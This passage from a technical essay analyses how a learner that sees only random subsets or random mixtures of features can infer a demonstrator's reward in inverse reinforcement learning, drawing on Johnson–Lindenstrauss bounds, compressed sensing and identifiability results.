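A ratio of this form has a Beta((k − l)/2, l/2) distribution. Its mean is again 1 − l/k, consistent with the rule in *Lecture Notes on Randomized Linear Algebra* (2016) that the squared length of a unit vector's projection onto a subspace is about the subspace's dimension divided by that of the whole space. *Simple, unified analysis of Johnson-Lindenstrauss with applications* (2024) gives the variance of a Beta(a, b) variable as ab/((a + b)²(a + b + 1)). For a = b = 25 this is 0.0049, so the standard deviation of rho² is 0.07.

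The two views hide the same share of w on average, but they differ in how much the share varies.

| Weights | rho² with a random subset | Standard deviation, subset | Standard deviation, mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight of 1 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| Four weights of ±0.5 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| A hundred weights of ±0.1 | always 0.5 | 0 | 0.07 |
| A random direction | Beta(25, 25) | 0.07 | 0.07 |

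The weights of ±0.1 must include both signs. With one-hot features, setting all hundred weights to +0.1 would make the reward constant, so the demonstrator would have no preferences to infer.

In the last row, w is uniform on the sphere of unit vectors. A fixed subset then hides fixed coordinates of a random unit vector, which is the situation after the exchange above, so the two views have the same distribution of rho². The variance formula also gives 0.0049 here, because the average of Σw_i⁴ over the sphere is 3/(k + 2).

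The contrast also exists outside inverse reinforcement learning. Lim and Durrant (2017), in *Linear Dimensionality Reduction in Linear Time*, ask when a random subset of coordinates preserves the lengths of data vectors as well as a random projection does. Their guarantee requires that no squared entry exceed c/k of the vector's squared length, and the number of coordinates it requires grows with c². For a vector with a single non-zero entry, c equals k, and the subset keeps either all of its length or none of it. They find that c is between about 2 and 10 in photographs, where the entries are pixel brightnesses, and between 56 and 71 in a sparse data set from drug discovery. Applying a reflection before taking the subset, to spread the entries over all coordinates, lowers c only a little on the drug discovery data, from 71 to 67 on one part of it. Random mixtures spread the entries fully,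 because they amount to applying a random rotation before taking the subset.

One reviewer of Haug and colleagues' paper asked how anyone could compute the teaching risk, rho, in practice, since its definition contains the unknown w. Random mixtures have another advantage here, because the Beta distribution does not depend on w. If a learner receives 50 random mixtures of 100 features, we can calculate before the first demonstration that rho lies between 0.60 and 0.80 with a probability of about 95 per cent. The chance of a value below 0.5 is less than one in 10,000. For a learner that sees a subset of the features, we can calculate only the average unless we have some idea of how concentrated the weights are.

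### A bound based on the largest error

Theorem 1, the performance bound from the five-cell world, multiplies rho by the greatest distance between the feature expectations of two policies. With one-hot features this distance can be as large as √2/(1 − gamma), or 14.1 for gamma = 0.9. At rho = 0.71 the bound can therefore reach 10. But if every weight is ±0.1, all policies have values between −1 and 1, so the values of two policies can differ by at most 2.

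For one-hot features, a second bound uses the error on single features. Let u be any weights the learner could put on its observations, and let r = w − Aᵀu be the remainder. Suppose two policies match in the learner's view, and let d be the difference between their feature expectations.

1. Since A d = 0, the learner's reward gives both policies the same value, so w · d = r · d.
2. Each policy's feature expectations are non-negative and sum to 1/(1 − gamma). The positive entries of d therefore sum to at most 1/(1 − gamma), and the negative entries cancel them.
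3. The product r · d is greatest when the positive entries of d fall on the largest entry of r and the negative ones on the smallest.

This gives

|w · d| ≤ (max r_i − min r_i)/(1 − gamma) ≤ 2 max |r_i|/(1 − gamma).

The bound holds for every u, so we may use the u that makes it smallest, even if the learner never finds it. If the learner optimises the reward u · A phi(s) instead of matching feature expectations, the same expression bounds how far its policy falls short of the best one, but only if u is the learner's actual weights. Abbeel and Ng's remark about a remainder that the features do not express rests on the same reasoning.

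With a subset view, the learner can copy the visible weights but not the hidden ones, so its largest error is the largest hidden weight. For a general view, by linear programming duality, the smallest achievable largest error is the maximum of w · v over vectors v in the kernel whose absolute entries sum to at most 1. The teaching risk, rho, is defined the same way, but with a limit on the Euclidean length of v instead. This minimum is never greater than rho, and it can be much smaller if the kernel contains no vectors concentrated on a few features.

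### Why mixtures spread the error

According to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a random projection approximately preserves the distances between points in a finite set, and the number of dimensions it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of points. The lemma also implies a limit on the largest error left by random mixtures.

Suppose A is scaled so that its entries have variance 1/l, and the learner's weights are u = A w. Computing u requires w, which the learner doesn't have, but the bound only requires that u exist. The weight that u implies for feature i is the i-th entry of AᵀA w, which equals (A e_i) · (A w), where e_i is the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Without the projection, this inner product would be e_i · w = w_i, the true weight. The error on feature i is therefore the amount by which the projection changes the inner product.

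Li, Xia and Zhang (2018), in *Finite Sample Analysis of LSTD with Random Projections and Eligibility Traces*, state the result needed here. With probability at least 1 − delta, all k inner products are accurate to within epsilon if

l ≥ log(4k/delta)/(epsilon²/4 − epsilon³/6).

For small epsilon, the largest error is therefore at most about 2√(log(4k/delta)/l), which is of order √(log k/l). The logarithm appears because the chance of a large error on any single feature falls exponentially with l. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) explains the same effect for distances, where the number of random projections needed to control a finite family of directions at once grows only with the logarithm of the number of directions. Li, Xia and Zhang obtain an error of the same order in a related problem, estimating the value of a known policy from random mixtures of the features.

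Suppose there are 10,000 features, one of them has a weight of 1, and the learner receives 5,000 mixtures. The teaching risk is still about 0.71, and Theorem 1 still allows a gap of up to 10 for gamma = 0.9. But with a probability of at least 95 per cent, there is a choice of learner weights with an error of at most 0.11 on every feature, which limits the gap to 2.2. With a random subset of 5,000 features, the one important feature is hidden half the time, and then the gap can be 10.

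At k = 100 the formula is too weak to help. With delta = 0.05, it requires 216 mixtures to guarantee an error of at most 0.5, but 100 mixtures already reveal every weight. The actual errors are smaller than the formula suggests and can be estimated directly. If w has one weight of 1 and the rest are 0, its projection onto the row space has an entry of about 0.5 for the feature with weight 1 and entries of typical size 0.05 for the other 99. Multiplying this projection by 1.6 leaves an error of 0.2 on that feature and errors of up to about 0.2 on the rest.

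*On Sparsity and Sub-Gaussianity in the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma* (2024) proves that the guarantees for normal draws also hold for any distribution that has variance 1 and is 1-sub-Gaussian, which means, in a precise sense, that its tails are no heavier than the normal's. No other kind of random matrix would preserve lengths much better. *Optimal Bounds for Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transformations* (2018) shows that, for small enough epsilon and delta, no distribution of matrices can preserve the squared length of every vector to within epsilon with probability 1 − delta if l is below 4 log(1/delta)/epsilon² by a fixed factor.

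### When mixtures help and when neither view does

The same estimate for other weights gives the following typical values of the largest error, for k = 100 and l = 50.

| Weights | Largest error, subset | Largest error, mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| One weight of 1 | 0 or 1, equally likely | about 0.2 |
| Four weights of ±0.5 | 0 in 6 per cent of cases, otherwise 0.5 | about 0.2 |
| A random direction | about 0.25 | about 0.2 |
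| A hundred weights of ±0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 or slightly less |

Mixtures therefore help when a few weights are large. If only one feature matters, a learner that sees a subset has an even chance of missing it, while a learner that sees mixtures will almost certainly make a moderate error. A learner that can choose between the two and has reason to believe that few features matter should choose mixtures, unless it can find out which features those are.

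The advantage shrinks as the weight spreads over more features. With 25 weights of ±0.2, the largest error is only 0.2 even if the learner sets every weight to zero, so an estimated error of about 0.2 for mixtures is no improvement. With a hundred weights of ±0.1, setting every learner weight to zero leaves an error of 0.1 on each feature. The bound is then 2 × 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 2, the entire range between the best and worst conceivable policies.

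In this case, for half of all random mixtures, no choice of learner weights does better than setting them all to zero. Suppose the kernel of A contains a vector v whose entries have the same signs as those of w. Then w · v is 0.1 times the sum of the absolute entries of v, so by the duality above every choice of u leaves an error of at least 0.1 on some feature. When two perpendicular subspaces together span the whole space, exactly one of them contains a vector with a given pattern of non-zero signs, apart from cases of probability zero. The kernel and row space of A are such a pair. With l = 50, both are random 50-dimensional subspaces, so each is equally likely to contain a vector with the signs of w. If the row space contains one, a small multiple of it reduces all errors below 0.1, but typically not by much.

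Even when the largest error is small, good weights may also be hard for the learner to find. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (Dong and Yang, 2023) summarises known results for a learner that tries actions and observes their rewards, when the rewards are linear in d visible features up to an error of epsilon on each action. Finding an action within order epsilon of the best may require a number of trials exponential in d, while a number polynomial in d and 1/epsilon is enough for a loss of order epsilon √d. With d = 50 and epsilon = 0.2, epsilon √d is about 1.4, more than the entire reward of 1 in the example with a single weight. These results don't carry over directly to demonstrations, which show good behaviour without rewards, but they show why the existence of good weights and the ability to learn them need separate arguments.

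### Recognising the best state without its exact reward

Suppose that only one macrocell, a block of neighbouring cells with a shared one-hot feature, has a reward. If the learner sees only 50 of the 100 features, the rewarded macrocell's feature is hidden half the time. When it is hidden, the learner observes the same 50 zeros in all 50 hidden macrocells and cannot tell which of them the demonstrator is heading for.

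With mixtures, the learner observes a different column of A in each macrocell. If it uses a_1, the column for the rewarding macrocell, as its weights (again the choice u = A w), it assigns macrocell j the reward a_1 · a_j. This is about 1 for the rewarding macrocell, while the other 99 products are scattered around zero and the largest is typically about 0.35. Although this learner cannot express w, it recognises the best macrocell, just as a learner with a single mixture could recognise the tenant's compromise flat.

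A learner that only matches feature expectations also benefits. Suppose the demonstrator always stays in the rewarding macrocell. Another policy can match this behaviour only if a_1 is a weighted average of the other columns. This is impossible because the other columns' projections onto a_1 are at most about a third of its length. Only the demonstrator's behaviour therefore matches, even though the teaching risk is 0.71.

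The stray rewards do more damage when the discount factor gamma is smaller. Suppose the learner starts in a macrocell with a stray reward of 0.35, and the cells on the way to the right macrocell have no reward in its view. Staying is worth 0.35/(1 − gamma), and walking t steps to the right macrocell is worth gamma^t/(1 − gamma). The learner will therefore walk up to nine steps to reach the better reward when gamma = 0.9, but only one step when gamma = 0.5.

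The two views therefore cause losses for different reasons. With one-hot features, even a single random mixture has a different value in each of the 100 macrocells, so the readings are enough to determine where the demonstrator went. The loss comes from the learner's assumption that the reward is linear in those readings, and a learner that could reconstruct the features would avoid it. When a subset view hides 50 macrocells, those macrocells look identical to the learner, and a different assumption about the reward cannot separate them unless the learner also records position or movement.

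### Performance and teaching risk in a 20 by 20 grid

Haug and colleagues tested how well teaching risk predicts performance in a 20 by 20 grid of cells, divided into 100 macrocells of 2 by 2. The agent can move in four directions. For each l from 1 to 100, they drew five random view matrices A and a new random w for each. The demonstrator followed an optimal policy for w, and the learner then matched this policy through A with a version of Abbeel and Ng's search. Haug and colleagues plotted the learner's relative performance, on a scale from the worst policy (0) to the best (1), against the teaching risk, with separate plots for discount factors of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9.

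In all three plots, performance varies less from run to run when the teaching risk is lower, as Theorem 1 would suggest. When the risk is high, some learners do well and others badly.

The learners often do well even at a fairly high risk, and Haug and colleagues conclude that the bound is generally too conservative. It is loose partly because random weights are small. If w points in a random direction in 100 dimensions, its largest entry is about 0.25 and its smallest about −0.25. With gamma = 0.9, two policies then differ in value by at most about 5, while the bound at rho = 0.71 can be as large as 10. Travel time between macrocells lowers both numbers. If the weights were all positive, the bound would be looser still. For weights drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, three quarters of the squared length of w lies along the constant reward, which affects no choice but still counts towards rho.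 Haug and colleagues do not specify the distribution they used.

Learners with a high teaching risk also do better when gamma is larger. Haug and colleagues explain that reaching good states quickly matters more when gamma is small. An agent that discounts heavily has to find a good macrocell nearby, so it needs to know where the rewards are. At gamma = 0.5, for example, a reward ten steps ahead has a weight of only 0.001. If the agent discounts little, knowing of one good macrocell is enough, even if it is far away. The example with stray rewards is consistent with this, since the learner with the larger gamma walks past a false reward that stops the other learner.

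No later paper seems to have repeated the experiment. *Learner-aware Teaching* (2019), a follow-up from the same group, uses grids with three types of reward object and studies learners that prefer to avoid certain distracting objects. *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar world, with 16 by 16 cells, 64 macrocells and a random reward vector, but does not restrict which features the learner sees.

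### What random weights hide

In the 2018 plots, the teaching risk depends almost entirely on the number of mixtures, l. If the entries of A are normal, rho² is close to 1 − l/100 in every run. The risk then rarely falls to 0.5 or below unless the learner receives at least about 75 mixtures, so only about a quarter of the points lie in the lower half of the risk axis. The plots therefore cannot separate the effect of a low teaching risk from the effect of more observations. A learner with 90 mixtures might match the demonstrator more reliably for reasons unrelated to the direction of w.

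If w has a random direction, replacing the mixtures with random subsets would hardly change the horizontal positions of the points, because rho then has the same distribution in both views, as the table of standard deviations shows. The performance could still differ, because hidden macrocells look identical in one view and distinct in the other. But an experiment with random weights never includes the cases where the teaching risks diverge most, and real preferences could plausibly produce such cases. A driver may care a great deal about collisions and very little about most other things a camera can measure.

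An experimenter could separate the two effects by keeping l at 50 and giving a single macrocell all the reward. With random subsets, about half the learners would then have a teaching risk of 0 and the rest a teaching risk of 1, even though all had the same number of observations. With random mixtures, nearly every learner would have a teaching risk between 0.6 and 0.8.

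## Sparse features and a learner that knows how they were mixed

The teaching risk, rho, measures how much of w a learner misses if its reward must be linear in its readings. If states with different rewards give identical readings, as macrocells hidden by a subset view do, the learner cannot recover the difference in reward from those readings. But if the readings differ between those states, the learner can avoid the loss by considering a wider class of rewards.

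In the grid with 100 macrocells, even one random mixture gives each macrocell j its own reading a_j. A learner that can assign any reward to any reading can therefore express the true reward exactly, by assigning w_j to a_j. It has to estimate 100 numbers, as many as a learner that sees all the features, and it doesn't need to know A, because each reading identifies its macrocell.

A single random mixture almost surely separates any finite set of different feature vectors, but the closest two of 100 standard normal draws typically differ by only about 0.0003, so slight noise makes them indistinguishable. With 50 mixtures, the closest two columns of A are typically six or seven units apart. If the learner fits a separate reward to each reading, it also learns nothing about states whose readings it has not seen. To generalize to new states, it has to reconstruct phi(s) from A phi(s) and then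 fit k weights as usual.

### Reconstructing the features

A learner that knows A has l equations for k unknown features. When l is smaller than k, infinitely many feature vectors fit each reading. The learner can still find the right one if the features are sparse, meaning that at most n of them are non-zero in any state. For example, a kitchen contains only a few of the thousands of kinds of object that a household robot might have features for. *Theory and Applications of Compressed Sensing* (Kutyniok, 2012) surveys the mathematics of this problem.

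Suppose a robot observes tables that each hold at most one kind of fruit, and the three features are the amounts of apples, pears and plums. The demonstrator values all three equally, so w = (0.58, 0.58, 0.58). The robot receives two mixtures of these amounts, given by a matrix with rows (1, −0.5, −0.5) and (0, 0.87, −0.87). The matrix's columns are three unit vectors in the plane, 120 degrees apart. A table with c units of one fruit gives a reading equal to c times that fruit's column.

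The three arrows sum to zero, so the kernel of A is the line through (1, 1, 1). The weights w lie on this line, and rho is 1. Any reward that is linear in the readings gives the three fruits values that sum to zero, so a learner that gives apples a positive value must give pears or plums a negative one. The robot can still tell the kind of fruit from a reading's direction and the amount from its length, and the true reward is 0.58 times that length.

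*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the term non-linear superposition only for features that some decoder can read accurately but no linear decoder can. The total amount of fruit is one such feature. If the three kinds are equally common and come in similar amounts, the total is uncorrelated with both readings, so the best linear formula explains none of its variance.

To see how many mixtures the learner needs, suppose that two feature vectors x and x', each with at most n non-zero entries, give the same reading. Then A(x − x') = 0, and x − x' has at most 2n non-zero entries, so some set of at most 2n columns of A is linearly dependent. The spark of A is the smallest number of linearly dependent columns, and Kutyniok's survey shows that readings uniquely determine all such sparse vectors exactly when n is less than half the spark. If A has l rows of random normal entries,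 any l of its columns are almost surely independent, so the spark is l + 1. So 2n mixtures are enough, or ten mixtures when five of 100 features are active. If two sparse vectors give the same reading, the learner can't tell them apart from the measurements alone, as the textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) points out.

Finding the sparse vector is harder than proving that it is unique. There are about 75 million ways to choose five features out of 100, and the general problem is NP-hard, so researchers know of no efficient method that always works. The usual substitute is l1 minimisation, which picks the feature vector with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that fit the reading. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

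For a table with one apple, the vectors that fit the reading are (1 + t, t, t), where t is any number. Their absolute entries sum to |1 + t| + 2|t|, which is smallest at t = 0, so the learner finds the apple. *On the Theorem of Uniform Recovery of Random Sampling Matrices* (2012) gives the general condition, called the null space property. L1 minimisation recovers every vector with at most n non-zero entries if and only if, in every non-zero kernel vector, the absolute values of any n entries sum to less than those of the rest. In the fruit example, the kernel vector is (1, 1, 1), so any one entry is 1 and the other two sum to 2. For random matrices, on the order of n log(k/n) mixtures are enough.

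### Restricted isometry

Because the null space property is often hard to verify, much of the theory relies on a condition about lengths. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, define the restricted isometry constant delta_n as the smallest number for which

(1 − delta_n)|x|² ≤ |Ax|² ≤ (1 + delta_n)|x|²

holds for every x with at most n non-zero entries. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma preserves distances within a finite set of points, whereas this condition covers all of the infinitely many sparse vectors. The difference between two sparse vectors has at most 2n non-zero entries. If delta_2n is below 1, no two of them collide, and if it is small, A approximately preserves all the distances between them.

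For the fruit matrix, any two columns have an inner product of −0.5, so a vector with entries x1 and x2 for two of the fruits has |Ax|² = x1² + x2² − x1 x2. This is half of |x|² for (1, 1) and one and a half times |x|² for (1, −1). These are the extremes, so delta_2 = 0.5. *On the Theorem of Uniform Recovery of Random Sampling Matrices* gives 0.62 as a threshold below which the null space property holds, and the fruit matrix is below it. Candes and Tao's original condition for l1 minimisation is stricter, requiring a certain sum of constants to be below 1. Conditions of this kind are sufficient but not necessary, and l1 minimisation works for the fruit matrix even though its sum is 1.21.

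Now suppose that the pear column is only 5 degrees from the apple column, and the plum column is at a right angle to the apple column. Any two columns are still independent, and l1 minimisation still succeeds if the readings are exact. But replacing an apple with a pear changes the reading by only 0.09, compared with 1.73 before, and delta_2 is 0.996. A small measurement error could make the learner mistake one fruit for the other. *Conditions for Unique Reconstruction of Sparse Signals Using Compressive Sensing Methods* (2017) warns that a unique solution can be highly sensitive to noise in this way.

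Candes and Tao prove that random normal matrices satisfy their condition with overwhelming probability if few enough features are active. Their proof covers far fewer active features than the method handles in practice. For 100,000 features and 50,000 mixtures, it covers about 23 active features. In their experiments with half as many measurements as unknowns, l1 minimisation recovered vectors with up to about 17 per cent non-zero entries, which would be 17,000 of the 100,000 features.

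With a subset view, delta_1 is already 1, because if the view hides feature i, a vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere is mapped to zero. For example, a robot with no plum sensor can't distinguish a table with only plums from an empty table. Kutyniok excludes this case by assuming that A has no zero columns.

Seeing only a subset of the features can be enough if the features are built from a few hidden components rather than being sparse themselves. Kutyniok gives the example of a signal made of a few frequencies, which l1 minimisation reconstructs perfectly from its values at random points. Each frequency affects all the values, so the visible values carry information about the unseen ones, whereas the apples on a table carry no information about the plums.

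### When a linear readout is accurate enough

A learner that keeps its linear reward can still do well if each feature has an approximate linear readout. Suppose each feature i has a vector b_i such that b_i · A phi(s) is within epsilon of phi_i(s) in every state s. If the learner uses the weights u = w_1 b_1 + … + w_k b_k, its reward differs from the true reward by at most epsilon (|w_1| + … + |w_k|) in every state.

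Research on language models has produced bounds on the number of mixtures this takes. Each layer of a language model represents a text as a list of neuron activations. Many researchers assume that this list is a weighted sum of feature directions, written A phi(s) in the notation used here, and that there are more features than neurons, which they call superposition. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate the claim that activations have this form from the claim that linear readouts can recover the features.

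Garg and colleagues prove that linear readouts need many more mixtures than l1 minimisation does. The readout for feature i also picks up b_i · a_j from every other active feature j. In the worst case all these errors have the same sign, so each has to be below about epsilon/n. With l mixtures, the inner products of random directions shrink only in proportion to 1/√l, so random directions require on the order of n² log k mixtures. They also prove that no choice of A and b_i can do much better, because at least order n² log(k/n)/log n mixtures are necessary. Applying a bias and an activation function to the readout doesn't change this significantly.

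Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, requires only that the readouts be accurate with high probability for any one set of active features chosen independently of a random A. The errors then mostly have random signs and partly cancel, and on the order of n log k mixtures are enough. The table shows these results for 10,000 features, at most ten of them active, with epsilon = 0.5 for the linear readouts and a failure probability of 5 per cent for the random constructions.

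| Method and guarantee | Order of l | Mixtures for k = 10,000, n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search, all sparse states | 2n | 20 |
| L1 minimisation, all sparse states | n log(k/n) | 69 times a constant |
| Linear readout, one set of active features | n log k | 1,032 |
| Linear readout, all sparse states | n² log k | 17,133 |

The last figure comes from Garg and colleagues' random construction, with no attempt to improve its constants. It exceeds the number of features, so the guarantee is useless at this size. Vompa's guarantee requires a much smaller number, but a learner that plans with its estimated reward should rely on it cautiously. Such a learner compares many states and prefers those with the highest estimated reward, which may include rare states where the readout errors add up, even if the readout is accurate in typical states.

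### Sparse weights

A demonstrator may also care about only a few features, even if all of them are active in every state. Assuming sparse reward weights helps the learner in a different way from assuming sparse features, though the two are easy to confuse.

Suppose the features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variance, and the learner could observe rewards as well as readings. The linear formula u that best predicts the reward from the readings then satisfies A Aᵀ u = A w. The learner knows the left-hand side, so it has l equations for w. If at most n weights are non-zero and A is a random mixture view with at least 2n rows, these equations determine w. The learner then knows the demonstrator's weights but still cannot compute the reward of a given state, because A phi(s) does not determine w · phi(s). If the features are sparse instead, the learner can reconstruct every state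 but still has to infer all k weights from behaviour. With a subset view, A w contains only the visible weights, so sparsity does not help the learner find the hidden ones.

When a learner sees every feature, sparse weights can also reduce the number of demonstrations it needs. Lou and Zhao (2020), in *Compressed imitation learning*, a Stanford course project, tried this on CartPole, a simulated cart that balances a pole by moving left or right. They expanded the four state variables into 500 random non-linear features and trained an expert by reinforcement learning. Their learner modelled the expert's action values, rather than its reward, as linear in the features. It saw 21 examples of the expert's actions and looked for weights with a small sum of absolute values under which the expert's action always scored higher than the other action. Because weights of zero nearly satisfy these constraints,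 they also penalised the weights' distance from a random target vector.

The learner balanced the pole almost perfectly, while plain behaviour cloning, which fits the expert's actions directly, needed well over 500 examples to do so consistently. But CartPole is an easy test, and the result shows that the learner performed well, not that it recovered the expert's weights. When Lou and Zhao gave the learner the expert's action values instead, the weights it reconstructed were not sparse, and its average score was 157 out of 200. They did not check whether the features of the demonstrated states satisfy restricted isometry. The theorems above also assume equations, but observed actions give only inequalities.

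*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* applies sparsity to changes in the reward over time. Among all the time-varying rewards that explain a policy, it looks for one that changes as rarely as possible. The algorithm works backwards from the last step, extending each interval for as long as a constant reward can explain the behaviour, then starting a new one. Unlike general sparse recovery, the algorithm finds an exact optimum in polynomial time. In a 5 by 5 grid with 50 time steps and five reward changes, it found all five when given the exact policy. It needed 8 million trajectories to find all five from demonstrations, and with 200,000 it found only about one on average.

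The paper's other assumption is that the reward at each time is a weighted sum of the same few unknown feature functions. A matrix whose columns are the rewards at successive times then has low rank. Minimising the rank directly is hard, so the method minimises the sum of the matrix's singular values, just as one can look for a sparse vector by minimising the sum of its absolute entries. In a test with two features, one for a home cell and one for a water cell, the method recovered both up to a choice of basis, which the experimenters fixed by comparing the result with the true features. When they added walls to the grid, the learned reward predicted behaviour almost as well as the true one, with log-likelihoods of −1.252 and −1.250 respectively. A standard maximum-entropy learner that was given the true features but assumed a constant reward reached −1.324. The learner observed every state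 in both experiments, so the assumptions made up for unknown features rather than missing observations.

### Noise, dense features and unknown mixtures

Sparse recovery tolerates some noise. Vompa cites a result that l1 minimisation is stable if delta_2n is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, meaning that small errors in the readings cause only proportionally small errors in the recovered features. Sparse recovery also tolerates features that are only approximately sparse, with a few large entries and many small ones. Kutyniok considers exact sparsity unrealistic in most applications. Some features, such as a car's speed and its distance from the next car, are rarely close to zero, so a long list of such features would not be even approximately sparse.

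If a state has more active features than the learner assumes, the reconstruction can be badly wrong without warning. One apple and one pear give the fruit robot the same reading as minus one plum. L1 minimisation selects minus one plum, because the absolute values of its entries sum to 1 rather than 2, and the robot assigns the table a reward of −0.58 instead of 1.15. Knowing that amounts cannot be negative would prevent this mistake. But even then, one fruit of each kind gives the same reading as an empty table, so no decoder can distinguish the two.

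The learner also needs to know A. If it doesn't, it can try to estimate A and the features together from many readings, a task called dictionary learning. Even a successful estimate doesn't determine the order and scale of the features, but this is harmless because the reward weights can adapt to both. It is harder to show that the estimate is right. Kutyniok noted in 2012 that there were almost no proofs that the algorithms converge.

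Vompa tested several sparse autoencoders, neural networks that learn such a dictionary, on the activations of existing models. For the image model CLIP, reconstructing the features in repeated steps instead of one raised the explained variance from 0.70 to about 0.76. Results for the language model Qwen3-4B were mixed. Replacing its activations with the reconstruction increased its prediction loss by 0.10 with the single-step method, 0.04 with a method that adds one feature at a time, and 0.13 with 16 rounds of Vompa's own method. The true features of these models are unknown, so the tests measure how well the learned features reproduce the activations, and a good score does not prove that the learned features are the true ones.

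Even a learner that reconstructs the features perfectly faces the same ambiguity as one that sees every feature. Suppose the fruit demonstrator only chooses between one apple, one pear and one plum. She picks each equally often, which shows that she values them equally but not whether she likes fruit. All the attainable differences are perpendicular to (1, 1, 1), so in this environment the robot with two mixtures and a linear reward learns as much as one that sees all three features. To find out whether she likes fruit, either robot would have to see her choose between one apple and two, or between an apple and an empty table.

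## Several views, several environments, and features added by a teacher

More sensors help a learner determine mu(pi), the features that the demonstrator's policy collects. The fruit robot, for example, would see more of what lies on each table. New environments help a learner determine w, because new choices show more of what the demonstrator likes.

### One policy through several views

Suppose a learner observes the same policy through m known view matrices, for example because a robot carries different sensors on different days. From each view A_i, it estimates the average readings A_i mu(pi). Stacking the matrices gives m × l equations for the k entries of mu(pi), which have exactly one solution when the stacked matrix has rank k. The views can cover different trajectories, because the learner uses only their averages, but the demonstrator must follow the same policy throughout.

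The two kinds of view need very different numbers of repetitions when k = 100 and l = 10. Nine random mixture views supply only 90 equations, and a tenth brings the number to 100. A new random row almost surely lies outside the span of fewer than 100 earlier ones, so the 100 stacked rows almost surely have rank 100, and ten mixture views are enough.

A random subset of ten of the 100 features misses any given feature with probability 0.9, and m independent subsets all miss it with probability 0.9^m. The expected number of unseen features is therefore 100 × 0.9^m. This is about 35 after ten views and falls below one when m exceeds log 100/log(1/0.9) = 43.7, so after 44 views. The chance that the learner has seen every feature by then is only about 37 per cent, and raising it to 95 per cent takes 72 views. Later views mostly repeat features the learner has already seen. If the learner can choose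 its subsets, ten that do not overlap cover every feature.

However, mixtures are more sensitive to noise. The smallest singular value of a 100 by 100 matrix of standard normal entries is typically about 0.05, so an error of 0.01 in the readings can become an error of 0.2 in mu(pi). With twenty views, the smallest singular value is about 4, and the same error in the readings produces an error of at most 0.0025 in mu(pi).

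A full stack of views recovers the feature expectations mu(pi) but not the reward weights w. Knowing mu(pi) is enough to match the demonstrator's performance in the same environment, but if the tenant always takes the compromise flat, her weights can still lie anywhere in the 62-degree wedge. A model of her errors, such as the maximum-entropy model, narrows the range further, but it can't determine any aspect of her weights that doesn't affect her choices in this environment.

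### Choices in new environments

When a demonstrator always acts optimally, each environment adds linear inequalities that the reward must satisfy. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish ambiguity about the reward's unit and zero point, which no experiment can remove, from ambiguity that further environments can resolve. For example, if someone else rents the compromise flat and the tenant takes the central one, the learner can infer that w2 ≥ w1, and the wedge of possible weights shrinks from 62 degrees to 31.

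A learner with full control of the transition probabilities can do much better. In Amin and Singh's procedure, it first pairs up the states and lets the demonstrator either stay in a state or move to its partner. Each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar search finds the worst. In every other state, the demonstrator then chooses between staying and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability alpha and to the best state otherwise. The learner adjusts alpha to approach the value at which the demonstrator is indifferent, which gives the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The searches for all states run in parallel, so on the order of log(d/epsilon) experiments determine d rewards to within epsilon. For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, this takes about 20 experiments.

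Few experimenters have that much control. Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only build walls in a maze. An agent that walks straight to a square x might also value a square y, and one maze may not show whether it does. With a discount factor of 0.8 and no other rewards, if the agent heads for y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11, then y must be worth at least 0.8^7 ≈ 0.21 times as much as x. Their algorithm picks the maze guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of candidate rewards. They tested it on 10 by 10 mazes in which one square was worth 10 and five were worth 1. Even the best of 100 mazes, used alone, left an error of more than 5 on some square.

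The learner may also be unable to choose what it observes. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh study a learner that faces a series of tasks, each with a known reward that is added to the human's lasting preferences. The learner proposes a policy for each task, and the human demonstrates a better one only if the proposal falls short by more than epsilon. If the tasks are too repetitive, the learner may never identify the preferences, but it makes at most 2d(d + 1) log(4√d/epsilon) mistakes, where d is the number of features. The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid of candidate weights and acts on its centre. After each correction, it discards the half that conflicts with the demonstration.

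The proof requires that the true weights are never in the discarded half. If the learner sees only some of the features, there may be no weights on those features that agree with every correction, and the learner can keep making mistakes indefinitely. It can notice the problem by counting its mistakes. With two features and epsilon = 0.1, on the paper's normalised scale, the bound is 48, so a learner that makes a 49th mistake can conclude that one of its assumptions is false.

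### Two discount factors and a rank condition

With beta = 1, a maximum-entropy demonstrator's policy determines the reward up to one free function, which Cao and colleagues show is her value function, v. Her choices depend on the combination of an action's immediate reward and the value of the state it leads to. A second demonstrator with the same reward but a different discount factor helps to separate the two. If the second demonstrator's discount factor is zero, for example, her choices depend only on immediate rewards, so they show how the actions within each state compare. The choices of a more patient demonstrator then show how the states compare.

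In general, both policies must lead to the same reward for every state s and action a:

log pi_1(a|s) + v_1(s) − gamma_1 E_1[v_1(s')] = log pi_2(a|s) + v_2(s) − gamma_2 E_2[v_2(s')],

where E_1 and E_2 average over the next state s' in the two environments. This gives |S| × |A| equations for the 2|S| unknown values of v_1 and v_2. The constant that can be added to any reward always remains free. Cao and colleagues prove that if nothing else does, there are just two possibilities: the reward is determined up to a constant, or no reward explains both policies.

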